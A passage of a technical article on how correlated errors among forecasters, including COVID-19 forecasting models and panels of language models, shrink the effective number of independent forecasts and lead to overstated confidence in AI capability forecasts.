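# Stating confidence in AI capability forecasts when the forecasting models are related

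## Ensembles of forecasts, shared errors and stated confidence

A forecast of AI capabilities is a statement about what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, or when they will first do a given thing. Governments and companies use such forecasts to decide when a rule should take effect, how much computing to buy and which risks to prepare for first. The forecasts are usually made in groups, and a group of forecasts of the same quantity is called an ensemble. Some teams fit several curves to the same data, some apply several methods to the same question, and others put the question to a dozen experts or to several language models. Each forecast in an ensemble may come from a person, a language model or a forecasting model. A forecasting model is a statistical or judgmental procedure that produces a forecast, as distinct from an AI model, whose abilities are often the subject of the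 forecast.

Suppose that ten forecasters each name the date on which an AI system will first run a chemistry laboratory without human staff. Their dates are evenly spaced from the start of 2034 to the start of 2038, so the average is the start of 2036. This is close agreement on such an open question, but the dates alone don't show why the forecasters agree. A reader needs to know that to judge how likely the true date is to fall near 2036, or even between 2034 and 2038.

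### Why forecasts agree

Forecasters may agree because each has come close to the truth independently, or because they share an error. Ten people who measure a room with ten different tape measures will agree to within a centimetre or so and be about right. They would agree even more closely if they shared one misprinted tape, but they would all be wrong by the same amount.

The spread of an ensemble is how far its members' forecasts differ from one another, usually expressed as a standard deviation. The error correlation is the degree to which members err in the same direction on the same questions. It is zero when one member's error does not help predict another's, and one when they all err together. The shared error is the part of the error that all members have in common. It remains after averaging and is not reflected in the spread.

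Agreement can accompany small errors without being a sign of skill. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) sorts the return forecasts of a council of AI advisers by how much the advisers disagreed. The council's mean error was 10.31 percentage points in the quarter of cases with the least disagreement and 21.05 in the quarter with the most. A baseline that assumes no change in price had errors of 9.89 and 21.15 points in the same two groups. Low disagreement largely coincided with periods when prices were about to move little, in which almost any sensible forecast would have done well.

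Old information can also cause misleading agreement. In the economic model of *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), agents forecast a changing quantity from observations of different ages. If all the observations age together, the forecasts drift towards the same long-run mean, so disagreement falls while each agent's real uncertainty rises. AI capabilities have no obvious long-run mean, but forecasters who all rely on last year's trend line can converge on it in much the same way.

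### What correlation does to the average and to the spread

The effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Let n members forecast the same quantity, and write each forecast as the truth plus an error. Assume that the errors average out to zero over many questions, that each has the same variance s² (so that a typical miss is about s), and that any two of them have correlation r. The error of the average forecast is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Its variance therefore contains n terms of size s² and n(n − 1) terms of size r·s², all divided by n²:

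variance of the average = s²(1/n + (1 − 1/n)r)

The variance is s²/n when r is zero, so it approaches zero as forecasters are added, but when r is above zero it can never fall below r·s², however many forecasters there are.

The same result yields the effective number, that is, how many independent forecasts would be worth as much as the correlated ones in hand. Independent forecasts would give a variance of s² divided by their number. Setting that equal to the expression above gives

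effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

and, as n grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, no crowd of any size is worth more than two independent forecasters.

Now for the spread. The truth is the same for everyone, so the difference between two forecasts is just the difference between their errors, which has variance 2s²(1 − r). The variance that a reader should expect to see between the members is half of that:

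expected visible variance between members = s²(1 − r)

When the correlation r between members' errors is positive, each error can be split into a shared part with variance r·s² and a private part with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging the forecasts shrinks only the private part, which is also the only part that comparing them reveals. For members of a given accuracy, a higher correlation therefore makes the ensemble look more precise by narrowing its spread, while increasing the error of its average.

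If a single forecaster typically misses by three years and the error correlation is 0.8, the ten laboratory forecasts have an effective number of independent forecasts of about 1.2. Their expected visible spread is about 1.3 years, which matches the spread of the ten evenly spaced dates. A reader who treats the forecasters as independent will divide 1.3 by the square root of ten, get a standard error of about 0.4 years, and report a 95% interval from spring 2035 to autumn 2036. The correct standard error is about 2.7 years, which gives a 95% interval from autumn 2030 to spring 2041.

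But other combinations of accuracy and correlation fit the same ten dates equally well. Every row in the table below produces the same visible spread. The figures in the last column hold if errors are normally distributed and the forecasts are the only information available.

| Typical error of one forecaster | Error correlation | Visible spread | Effective number | True standard error of the average | Chance that the date falls between 2034 and 2038 |
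|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 years | 0 | 1.3 years | 10 | 0.4 years | over 99% |
| 1.9 years | 0.5 | 1.3 years | 1.8 | 1.4 years | 84% |
| 3 years | 0.8 | 1.3 years | 1.2 | 2.7 years | 54% |
| 6 years | 0.95 | 1.3 years | 1.05 | 5.9 years | 27% |

A more general identity supports the same conclusion without any assumption about r. The squared error of the average forecast equals the members' mean squared error minus their disagreement, which is the mean squared distance of the members from their own average. This holds for every ensemble and every outcome. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, traces the identity back at least to 1983 and extends it from squared error to a wide family of accuracy scores. Among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the one with less disagreement has the less accurate average. Agreement is therefore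 a good sign only when it comes from members who have each become more accurate, and before the outcome is known, a reader can see the disagreement but has to guess the accuracy.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions about quantities that one can only estimate. Thirty answers from one model were equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models to about 1.65. Teams of models then read each other's answers and revised their own. Three rounds of this debate cut the spread within teams by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. Anyone who used the spread to measure uncertainty would therefore have become far more confident with hardly any gain in accuracy.

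### How little further forecasts can add

Statisticians knew of these limits long before anyone applied them to AI. Winkler (1981) set out a normal model for dependent sources in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources carries the same information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low". The value of each additional source can fall quickly, and even an unlimited number may leave a decision-maker well short of perfect information. In *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, Jacobs (1995) made the same comparison for experts who state probabilities, and found that the equivalent number of independent experts can sometimes be computed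 exactly and sometimes only bounded.

In the laboratory example, additional forecasters soon add little. At a correlation of 0.8, a second forecaster raises the effective number from 1 to 1.11. The tenth raises it by about 0.003, and an infinite number of further forecasters would take it only to 1.25. Adding one equally accurate forecaster whose errors were independent of the group's would raise it from 1.2 to 2.2, provided that the reader weighted the new forecast appropriately instead of averaging it equally with the other ten. The standard error would drop from 2.7 years to 2.0. Money for one more forecast is therefore better spent on different data or a different method.

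Economists found the same thing in practice. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a review of more than 200 publications, summarises Clemen's study with Guerard of US gross national product forecasts, using the notion of equivalent independent experts. For the current quarter, one econometric forecast was worth obtaining, but a second apparently was not. For more distant quarters, the econometric forecasts added little to a naive extrapolation.

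### What the formulas leave out

The formulas assume that the ensemble members share no bias, that they are equally good, and that r is known. All three assumptions are doubtful for forecasts of AI capabilities.

A group has a common bias when its forecasts tend to be too early or too late as a whole. The bias adds its square to the expected squared error of the average but doesn't change the spread of the forecasts. For example, the ten forecasters might all be two years early because they had a successful demonstration in mind, while the question requires a year of routine operation. The typical error of their average would then be about 3.4 years instead of 2.7. On a single question, a common bias can't be distinguished from a shared random error, because both shift the whole group by an unknown amount. Error correlation is a property of a group over many questions, so for a one-off question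 about AI the reader has to estimate it from similar questions.

Krüger notes that, for unbiased forecasts, equal weights are best when all ensemble members have equal error variances and all pairs have equal correlations. When members differ, better weights exist in principle, but estimating them takes a long record. Clemen reports that weights built on estimated correlations did badly in the large comparisons of the 1970s and 1980s, and that in one simulation study with fewer than 30 observations it was better to treat the errors as independent. This advice is sound for choosing weights, but a forecaster still has to account for the correlations when stating how wrong the combined forecast may be.

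The value of r is usually the largest unknown. Epidemiologists can estimate it from thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, but forecasters of AI capabilities have few such outcomes to use. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) puts the average at about 0.60 among models of US COVID-19 cases. For AI forecasts, r can be roughly estimated from the uncertainty that the forecasters themselves state. If each of the ten forecasters gives a standard deviation of three years, and those statements are honest and accurate, then independent forecasts should have a standard deviation of about three years. The actual figure is 1.3 years. Dividing the observed variance by the stated variance (1.8 by 9) and subtracting the result from one gives an implied correlation of 0.8. This estimate is rough because a variance calculated from only ten dates is noisy, and it is too low when forecasters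 are overconfident. If the same ten people had stated a standard deviation of two years when three was right, the implied correlation would have been only 0.55.

### Two ways to combine distributions

So far each forecaster has supplied a single date. Many supply a whole probability distribution, and ten of these can be used in two quite different ways.

The simpler way to combine forecasts is a mixture, or linear pool, which takes a weighted average of the members' probabilities for each possible outcome. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) gives the mixture's variance as the average variance within the members plus the variance between their means. The second term is zero when the members agree perfectly and cannot be negative, so agreement cannot make the mixture narrower than its members are on average.

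The alternative is to treat each distribution as a separate piece of evidence, as one would treat ten independent measurements, and multiply them together. For normal distributions of equal width, this divides the variance by the number of members. Here agreement counts, and every additional forecaster makes the answer more precise. Suppose that each of the ten gives a normal distribution with a standard deviation of three years, centred on their own date:

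| Combination of the ten distributions | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Mixture | 3.3 years |
| Separate evidence, errors independent | 0.9 years |
| Separate evidence, error correlation of 0.8 | 2.7 years |

If the correlation is 0.8, the figure of 2.7 years is correct. The mixture is then somewhat too wide, and multiplying without allowing for correlation gives a result that is too narrow by a factor of almost three.

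Probabilities of a yes-or-no event behave likewise. If ten forecasters each give a 70% chance that the laboratory system arrives before 2037, a mixture of their forecasts also gives 70%. If they started from even odds and each had independent evidence, multiplying their odds of seven to three would give more than 99.9%. The model in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) covers the cases in between. For equally good and equally correlated experts, it multiplies an individual's log-odds by a factor that equals the number of experts when they are independent, and approaches 1/r when they are many and dependent, where r is the correlation between them. For the ten forecasters, a correlation of 0.8 would raise the combined probability from 70% to about 74%. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) also concludes that the case for making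 a combined probability more extreme than the average grows with the number and diversity of the forecasters, and weakens when they collaborate or share resources.

The right way to combine forecasts depends on whether the ensemble's members have separate evidence. Three curves fitted to one dataset are competing interpretations of the same evidence. At most one of them describes the process that produced the data, and a mixture expresses the uncertainty about which one does. If three teams each ran their own experiment, they have separate evidence, and a mixture would lose most of the benefit of combining it. Most ensembles of AI forecasts are more like the three curves.

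Krüger proves that a mixture is underconfident by twice its members' average disagreement when their stated uncertainty matches their actual performance. In the example, this accounts for the whole difference between 3.3 and 2.7 years. The extra width often helps in practice because members tend to be overconfident, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) gives this as a reason why mixtures have done well in applications. This protection is weakest when overconfident members hardly differ, which is when AI forecasters need it most. According to *Forecast combinations*, such a mixture may remain overconfident because there is almost no disagreement to widen it. Averaging the members' quantiles (their 5% dates, their median dates and so on) is a popular alternative, but it typically yields a narrower distribution than the mixture and so offers even less protection against overconfidence.

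### Where the dependence comes from

In AI forecasting, ensemble members share data because many of them draw on the same few measurements of progress. They also share assumptions, for instance that spending on computing will keep growing at its recent rate. They share authors when one team devises several methods and judges whether each method's output looks reasonable. They share a definition of the target, so a badly chosen definition shifts every forecast at once. Forecasters also read one another's work. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), which argues that more AI agents do not amount to more evidence, describes an old problem from sensor networks in which a node passes on an estimate, receives it back as part of another node's estimate, and treats it as new confirmation.

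### Likelihood and confidence

A decision-maker needs to know the likelihood of an outcome, which is its stated probability, and the confidence behind the forecast. Confidence describes how well the evidence supports that probability.

Likelihood is best given as a number. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) recounts that before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in a written report that it had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report later maintained that he had expected readers to take this as "not too good".

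A probability alone does not indicate how much evidence supports it. A forecaster with almost no evidence may give an AI capability a 50% chance, the same as the chance of a fair coin landing heads. A single good experiment could change that forecast substantially, while further study will not change the probability for the coin. For this reason the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, among others, reports confidence separately from likelihood.

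The laboratory forecasts need both a probability and a statement of confidence in it. If the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the chance that the date falls between 2034 and 2038 is 54%. But 0.8 is only an assumption, and the same ten dates give a chance of 84% at a correlation of 0.5 and 27% at 0.95. A forecaster who finds the three values equally plausible should average over them, which gives 55%. An honest report would give that figure and add that confidence in it is low, because the forecasters worked from much the same material and nobody has measured how strongly their errors are correlated.

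## COVID-19 forecasts: what correlation costs when outcomes are known

U.S. COVID-19 forecasting teams left one of the fullest records of related forecasts and their outcomes. In April 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public collection of weekly forecasts. Universities, companies, government agencies and a few individuals submitted predictions of reported cases, hospital admissions and deaths, mostly for one to four weeks ahead. New outcomes arrived every week, so statisticians could measure how strongly the teams' errors were correlated instead of assuming a value.

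### How the Hub combined its forecasts

For every place and week, each team forecast deaths as 23 quantiles, from the 1st percentile to the 99th. The Hub combined the forecasts at each quantile, using an equally weighted average until July 2020 and the median after that. The CDC used the combined forecast in its official communications. The Hub also ran a naive baseline, which carried the latest weekly count forward and based its uncertainty on past weekly changes.

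Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 28 models that forecast deaths over 79 weeks, including the Hub's own baseline and ensemble. The ensemble's mean absolute error was 66% of the baseline's. The best single model did almost as well, at 67%, but nobody knew in advance which model that would be. The ensemble was the only forecast to beat the baseline in every location, and it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time, although it rarely came first.

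### Measuring the correlation

Dudley and Eisenberg subtracted reported cases from each of the Hub's case forecasts from July 2020 to December 2022, then correlated the errors for every pair of models that had at least a year in common. The average correlation was about 0.60, which makes 28 models equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

They then grouped the models by similarity. With three groups, the average correlation within a group was 0.82, and with four it was 0.91. Many pairs of models had correlations above 0.95, while correlations between groups were much weaker and sometimes negative. The Hub's models fell into a few families, and most teams relied on similar methods and the same counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. The figures are rough, because different pairs overlapped in different periods and a pair's correlation depends on which waves the overlap covers.

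### From 97% to 34%

To show how much accuracy an ensemble loses to this correlation, Dudley and Eisenberg imagine 28 unbiased models with independent errors, each 5% better than the baseline. They divide the relative error of 0.95 by 28 and get 0.03, an improvement of 97%. The Hub's actual ensemble improved on the baseline by 34%.

The 97% is too high. Averaging 28 independent forecasts divides the variance of the error by 28, but divides the typical error only by the square root of 28, about 5.3. The relative error would therefore be 0.18, an 82% improvement. That still leaves a wide gap, and the table shows how correlation or bias could explain it.

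| 28 forecasting models | Error relative to baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and unbiased, each at 0.95, error divided by 28 | 0.03 | 97% |
| The same models, error divided by √28 | 0.18 | 82% |
| The same models, with a shared bias that makes up a fifth of each one's mean squared error | 0.45 | 55% |
| Unbiased, each at 0.87 (the Hub's median model), error correlation of 0.60 | 0.68 | 32% |
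| The Hub's ensemble, as observed | 0.66 | 34% |

The fourth row comes very close to the observed result, partly by luck. The correlation of 0.60 comes from case forecasts and the 34% from death forecasts, and the real models varied in quality and were biased.

Bias needs separate treatment because a correlation coefficient measures only how errors vary together around their own averages. If every model predicted 100 deaths too few each week, on top of some independent error, the measured correlation would be zero and the average forecast would still be 100 deaths too low. In the third row of the table, bias alone removes almost a third of the improvement. Dudley and Eisenberg acknowledge that averaging cannot remove shared biases, but they attribute the whole gap to correlation.

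Cramer and colleagues found that the Hub's models shared biases, generally predicting too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while deaths were falling. Within one wave these errors are a bias, but over several waves they partly cancel in the average error and appear as correlation instead. The division between bias and correlation therefore depends on the period chosen. The distinction matters because a forecaster can correct for a known, stable bias by shifting the forecast, but can only allow for a shared error of unknown direction by widening the interval.

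### Rewarding independence

Forecasting competitions usually reward accuracy alone, which encourages teams to copy methods that already work. Dudley and Eisenberg propose dividing each model's error into a part correlated with the ensemble's error and a part independent of it, and rewarding teams for the independent part. A model would still have to beat a naive baseline, because random forecasts would also have independent errors. Hubs would publish each model's contribution to the ensemble and a table of error correlations. Teams could train their models to avoid the ensemble's errors, and organisers could give more weight to models that make different errors.

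Organisers could also combine each group of similar models first, so that a large group does not get more weight than a small one. *A Cluster-Aggregate-Pool (CAP) Ensemble Algorithm for Improved Forecast Performance of influenza-like illness* (2024) does this for influenza forecasts. One research team built seven of its 27 component models and another built six, so those two teams would have had almost half of the weight in a plain average.

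The proposal depends on whether adding a less accurate but different model can improve the combined forecast, and it can. Suppose two forecasts are too low by 1 and 0.5, so their average is too low by 0.75. Adding a third forecast that is too high by 1.5 makes the average exactly right, even though the third is the least accurate of the three. Even a third forecast that is too high by 3 would reduce the error of the average to 0.5.

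Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, looked for such cases in the Hub's death forecasts by scoring the ensemble with and without each model. They found a clear one in the Massachusetts forecasts for the week ending 25 December 2021. Eight of nine models predicted too few deaths. The ninth, CovidAnalytics-DELPHI, predicted far too many and was the least accurate, but it contributed the most to the ensemble because it raised the combined forecast towards the actual number of deaths. Nobody could have known four weeks earlier that its error would offset the others.

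Over the longer run, accuracy mattered more than independence. Across ten models, 50 states and 109 weeks, Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate models generally contributed more to the ensemble. The least accurate model worsened it most, and dropping any one of five models would have improved the average of the ten. Among models of similar accuracy, independence affected which contributed more. For example, USC-SI_kJalpha was somewhat less accurate than MOBS-GLEAM_COVID but improved the ensemble, while MOBS-GLEAM_COVID made it slightly worse.

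The most direct evidence against rewarding diversity comes from *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026), which tested ensembles built from many combinations of the models submitted to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub for five countries. Neither mixing types of model, such as simulations of transmission and purely statistical methods, nor combining models whose predictions lay further apart clearly improved performance. The paper recommends that organisers collect about four to six models and take a plain median.

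This result is a reason to distrust crude measures of diversity, but it does not show that independent errors have no value. Becker and colleagues point out that their pool contained no near-identical models, the kind that a reward for independence is meant to discourage. They also measured differences in method and in prediction, not the correlation of errors, and two quite different methods can miss the same new variant. They found that most of the gain comes from the first few models, as one would expect if errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.60, four models are worth 1.4 independent ones and 28 are worth only 1.6. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, also found diminishing returns beyond the first few models in US forecasts.

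An organiser should therefore pay extra for a model with a new method or unusual predictions only if it beats the naive baseline and its errors have proved to be different from those of the other models.

### Checking intervals against outcomes

The simplest test of stated uncertainty is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside their forecast intervals. Over many forecasts, 95% intervals should contain about 95% of outcomes, and 50% intervals about half. Lower coverage means the forecaster was overconfident.

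The Hub's death forecasts did fairly well on this test. Cramer and colleagues report that the ensemble's 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes and its 50% intervals contained 53%. Most of the individual models did worse, and three of them had 95% intervals that contained only about a third of outcomes. The ensemble's intervals were roughly as wide as a typical member's, but their centres were closer to the truth. The ensemble's better coverage did not come from disagreement among the teams. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* explains that averaging quantiles cancels the variation between models. Taking the median of each quantile has much the same effect.

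Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts and found that no team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographical scale. One likely reason case forecasts did worse than death forecasts is that infections show up in case counts before they show up in deaths, so people forecasting deaths could use recent cases as an early signal, while people forecasting cases had no such signal.

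Average coverage also does not show when the misses happen. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, coverage of the 95% intervals for cases fell below 50%. In November 2020, the ensemble's coverage was below 50% even one week ahead. In September 2021, the Hub removed case forecasts beyond one week from its main ensemble because it considered them unreliable, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts that December. In the last set it posted, as Omicron spread, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most locations at every horizon.

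Death forecasts had a milder form of the same problem. In some of the waves Cramer and colleagues examined, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide. A hospital planner who read the overall figure of 90% as one miss in ten, scattered at random, would have been unprepared for several misses in a row in the weeks when demand for beds was changing fastest.

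### Does a wide spread go with a large error?

A second test compares the spread of the members with the error of their average. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) describes the standard version, in which the average variance between members should match the mean squared error of the ensemble mean. The two match when the truth behaves like one more member. The test is valid only if the average bias is negligible, because the spread does not show it.

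Under the formulas for correlated errors, the spread of a large, unbiased ensemble of equally good members matches the typical error of its average when the error correlation is exactly 0.5. At higher correlations, the spread understates the error. The typical error is about 1.2 times the spread at a correlation of 0.60 and twice the spread at 0.8. A forecaster with a record of outcomes can calculate this ratio and widen the stated intervals to match.

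Even if spread is too small on average, it may still help show which forecasts are more reliable. Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee tested this in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (2026), using 324 simulated outbreaks and 14 forecasting models. They divided the spread of the models' forecasts by their mean and compared the result with the percentage error of the median forecast a week later. The correlation was 0.51. Even an ensemble whose spread exactly matched its true uncertainty could have reached only about 0.6, because an uncertain forecast sometimes lands near the truth by chance. The error was small when the models agreed closely but could be any size when they disagreed.

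This is encouraging for anyone relying on agreement, but the simulated data had no reporting delays or errors that could have misled all the models together. *Shape-based Evaluation of Epidemic Forecasts* (2022) scored the Hub's forecasts on whether they predicted the right shape of curve, such as a rise or a peak. Higher agreement usually went with better scores, but it didn't rule out very bad forecasts. Even among forecasts with high agreement, the Hub ensemble's worst score was close to −1, compared with overall scores of 0.40 for cases and 0.60 for deaths.

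### What AI forecasters cannot copy

All of these tests need a long record of outcomes. The evaluation of death forecasts alone covered 556,050 predictions. These were far from independent, since one variant could make the forecasts for many states wrong at once, but they spanned several waves. A question about when an AI system will first run a chemistry laboratory has only one outcome, which may not be known for a decade.

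Suppose two AI forecasters have answered ten questions with known outcomes, and their errors have a correlation of 0.60. By the usual approximation for normally distributed errors, the 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the two could be independent or close to duplicates. With 79 independent outcomes, the number of weeks in the death evaluation, the interval would run from 0.44 to 0.72.

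Weighting models by past performance requires a long record, and it was not always reliable even with weekly outcomes. According to *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, it worked well for COVID-19 deaths but less well for cases, because the skill of the case models changed from week to week.

AI capability forecasts also often look years ahead, while the Hub's looked weeks ahead. The Hub's death forecasts had about 76% more error four weeks ahead than one week ahead. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, the error was 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week, and Cramer and colleagues traced the largest part of the increase to deaths that rose further than the models had allowed for. The CDC could withdraw its case forecasts after a year and a half because the misses were already on record, but an overconfident team forecasting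 AI capabilities years ahead may not find out until decisions based on its forecast have been made.

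## Panels of language models as forecasters

A forecaster can give the same question, perhaps with some background, to a panel of language models, collect a probability from each, and report the mean or median. Each further answer costs almost nothing, so a panel of ten models is much cheaper than a panel of ten experts. Even when the models come from competing companies, the panel's value depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Researchers can measure this correlation on questions with known outcomes.

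### The silicon crowd and what followed

In an early success, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), twelve language models answered 31 yes-or-no questions from a live forecasting tournament, and their median forecast was statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from that of a crowd of 925 people. The outcomes had not yet happened, so no model could have seen them in training. But with only 31 questions, a considerable difference in accuracy could go undetected. Douven's *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) adds that the study tried only the median and did not explain where any gain from combining the models came from.

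Douven put 254 questions from the prediction market Manifold to 15 models. A logistic regression learned a weight for each model from 160 older questions, and Douven tested it on 94 questions whose outcomes became known only after every model's training data ended. The weighted forecast was more accurate than any single model or simple average. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) likewise found that two weaker models with learned weights could match or beat the strongest model in 11 of 16 comparison groups. Each group had about 70 such pairs on average, so luck may explain some of these successes. Adding more models did not consistently help.

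Combinations without learned weights have a poorer record. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a forecasting tournament about new ventures, the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, outscored every combination, including the top three models together and all 20 together. But as with the COVID-19 forecasts, a forecaster would not have known beforehand which model to pick.

### Three models worth little more than one

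Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, directly measured the correlation between language models' forecast errors. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with outcomes dated from 2019 to 2025. Spiro defined the error as the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a forecast of 80% has an error of −0.2 if the event happens and +0.8 if it doesn't. The error correlation was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77.

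At that correlation, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models, slightly below the 1.3 that Spiro gives. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 1.3. Averaging the three forecasts reduces the typical error, excluding bias, by 8%, compared with 42% for three independent models. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so their mean forecast is still 11 points too high on average.

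Some outcomes may have leaked into the training data, since many of the events happened before the models' training ended. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models gave the right answer with more than 95% confidence. Removing these 154 questions left 414, on which the average correlation was 0.78. This check misses leaks that reached only one or two models. Douven used a stricter rule, counting only questions settled after every model's training cutoff. In that study, the rule reduced the advantage of leading commercial models over small ones from 35.8% to 8.9%.

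For human forecasters, Spiro cites typical error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent forecasters. That range comes from earlier work on other questions, and the comparison may exaggerate the gap, because yes-or-no outcomes create some correlation on their own. Suppose that each of many events has a true chance of 50%, and that two forecasters misjudge it independently, typically by 20 points. Each outcome pushes both forecasters' errors in the same direction, so the errors have a correlation of 0.86 even though the misjudgements are independent.

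This effect is unlikely to explain all of Spiro's result. The Metaculus community's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.084, against 0.16 to 0.18 for the models, so about half of the models' squared error was avoidable. If the models had shared only the unavoidable half, their error correlation would have been about 0.5. The rest of the correlation may come from similar training, or from the models receiving only the question and its background while people could follow the news. For anyone stating uncertainty, the size of the correlation matters more than its cause, because unforeseen events and common training both produce shared errors that the spread of the panel's forecasts doesn't show.

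### Whether the models' bias reaches people

If human forecasters rely on language models, combining their forecasts with a model panel's adds less new evidence than it seems to. In a second study, Spiro looked for such an influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Spiro compared the last community forecast before that November with the first one after 1 February 2023. The community had moved slightly towards the answers the language models later gave, with a correlation of 0.20.

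Spiro controlled for movement towards the actual outcome, because people and models could both have been closer to the truth by then. After that adjustment, a 10-point gap between the models' forecast and the community's earlier one was associated with an extra shift of 0.23 points. The 95% interval ran from −0.27 to 0.73 points, so the effect could be zero.

The test is weak evidence about forecasters who consult language models every day. It had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size that Spiro measured, and Metaculus forecasters are more skilled than most people who ask a chatbot for a prediction. Spiro also compared the later community forecasts, some made only two months after ChatGPT's launch, with models that did not yet exist.

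A third study suggests influence in the other direction: the models may have absorbed common human misjudgements from their training text. Before ChatGPT's release, the community's average bias across five subject areas had a correlation of 0.87 with that of the models. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 points. But there were only 16 technology questions, and the resemblance disappeared in the later period, a change Spiro says may be sampling noise.

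### Accuracy, company and architecture

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covered far more models, though mostly on exam questions rather than forecasts. It used the answers of 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. Each model had answered more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions.

Two good models often agree because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On HELM, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses.

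They then used a regression to estimate which features of a pair went with more agreement on wrong answers:

| Feature of the pair | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Same base architecture | no data | +7.6 points |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

More accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, so the best models from several companies are likely to share errors on a panel even though they have different developers. Some of this effect may come from the questions. Highly accurate models fail mainly on questions that are unusually hard or have a faulty answer key, and on those every model may choose the same wrong option.

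Shared errors also make language models less reliable at checking one another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the rest, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. A language model that reviews a panel's forecasts is likely to miss the errors it shares with the panel.

### When a weaker model improves the panel

Adding a weaker model helps if it raises the variance of the members' forecasts by more than it raises their mean squared error. This is because the squared error of the average forecast equals the members' mean squared error minus that variance, which researchers on ensembles call diversity. For any set of numbers, the mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance. Applied to the members' errors, this makes their mean squared error equal to the squared error of the average forecast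 plus the variance of the errors. Since the outcome is the same for every member, the variance of the errors equals the variance of the forecasts.

The table shows how this affects a choice of models. Both events in the table happened, so a perfect forecast would have been 100% for each.

| Forecast | Event A | Event B | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 60% | 80% | 0.1000 |
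| Weaker model | 90% | 50% | 0.1300 |
| Average of the strong model and an exact copy | 60% | 80% | 0.1000 |
| Average of the strong model and the weaker model | 75% | 65% | 0.0925 |

Replacing the copy with the weaker model raises the members' mean squared error from 0.1000 to 0.1150, but it also adds diversity of 0.0225, so the squared error of the average forecast falls to 0.0925. If the weaker model had been much worse without disagreeing more, the average forecast would have become less accurate.

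Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, using 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters. They tried all 101 ways to divide five forecasts per question among five models, with at most three forecasts from any one model. The best allocation used two forecasts from a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fine-tuned for forecasting, one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and none from Kimi K2.5.

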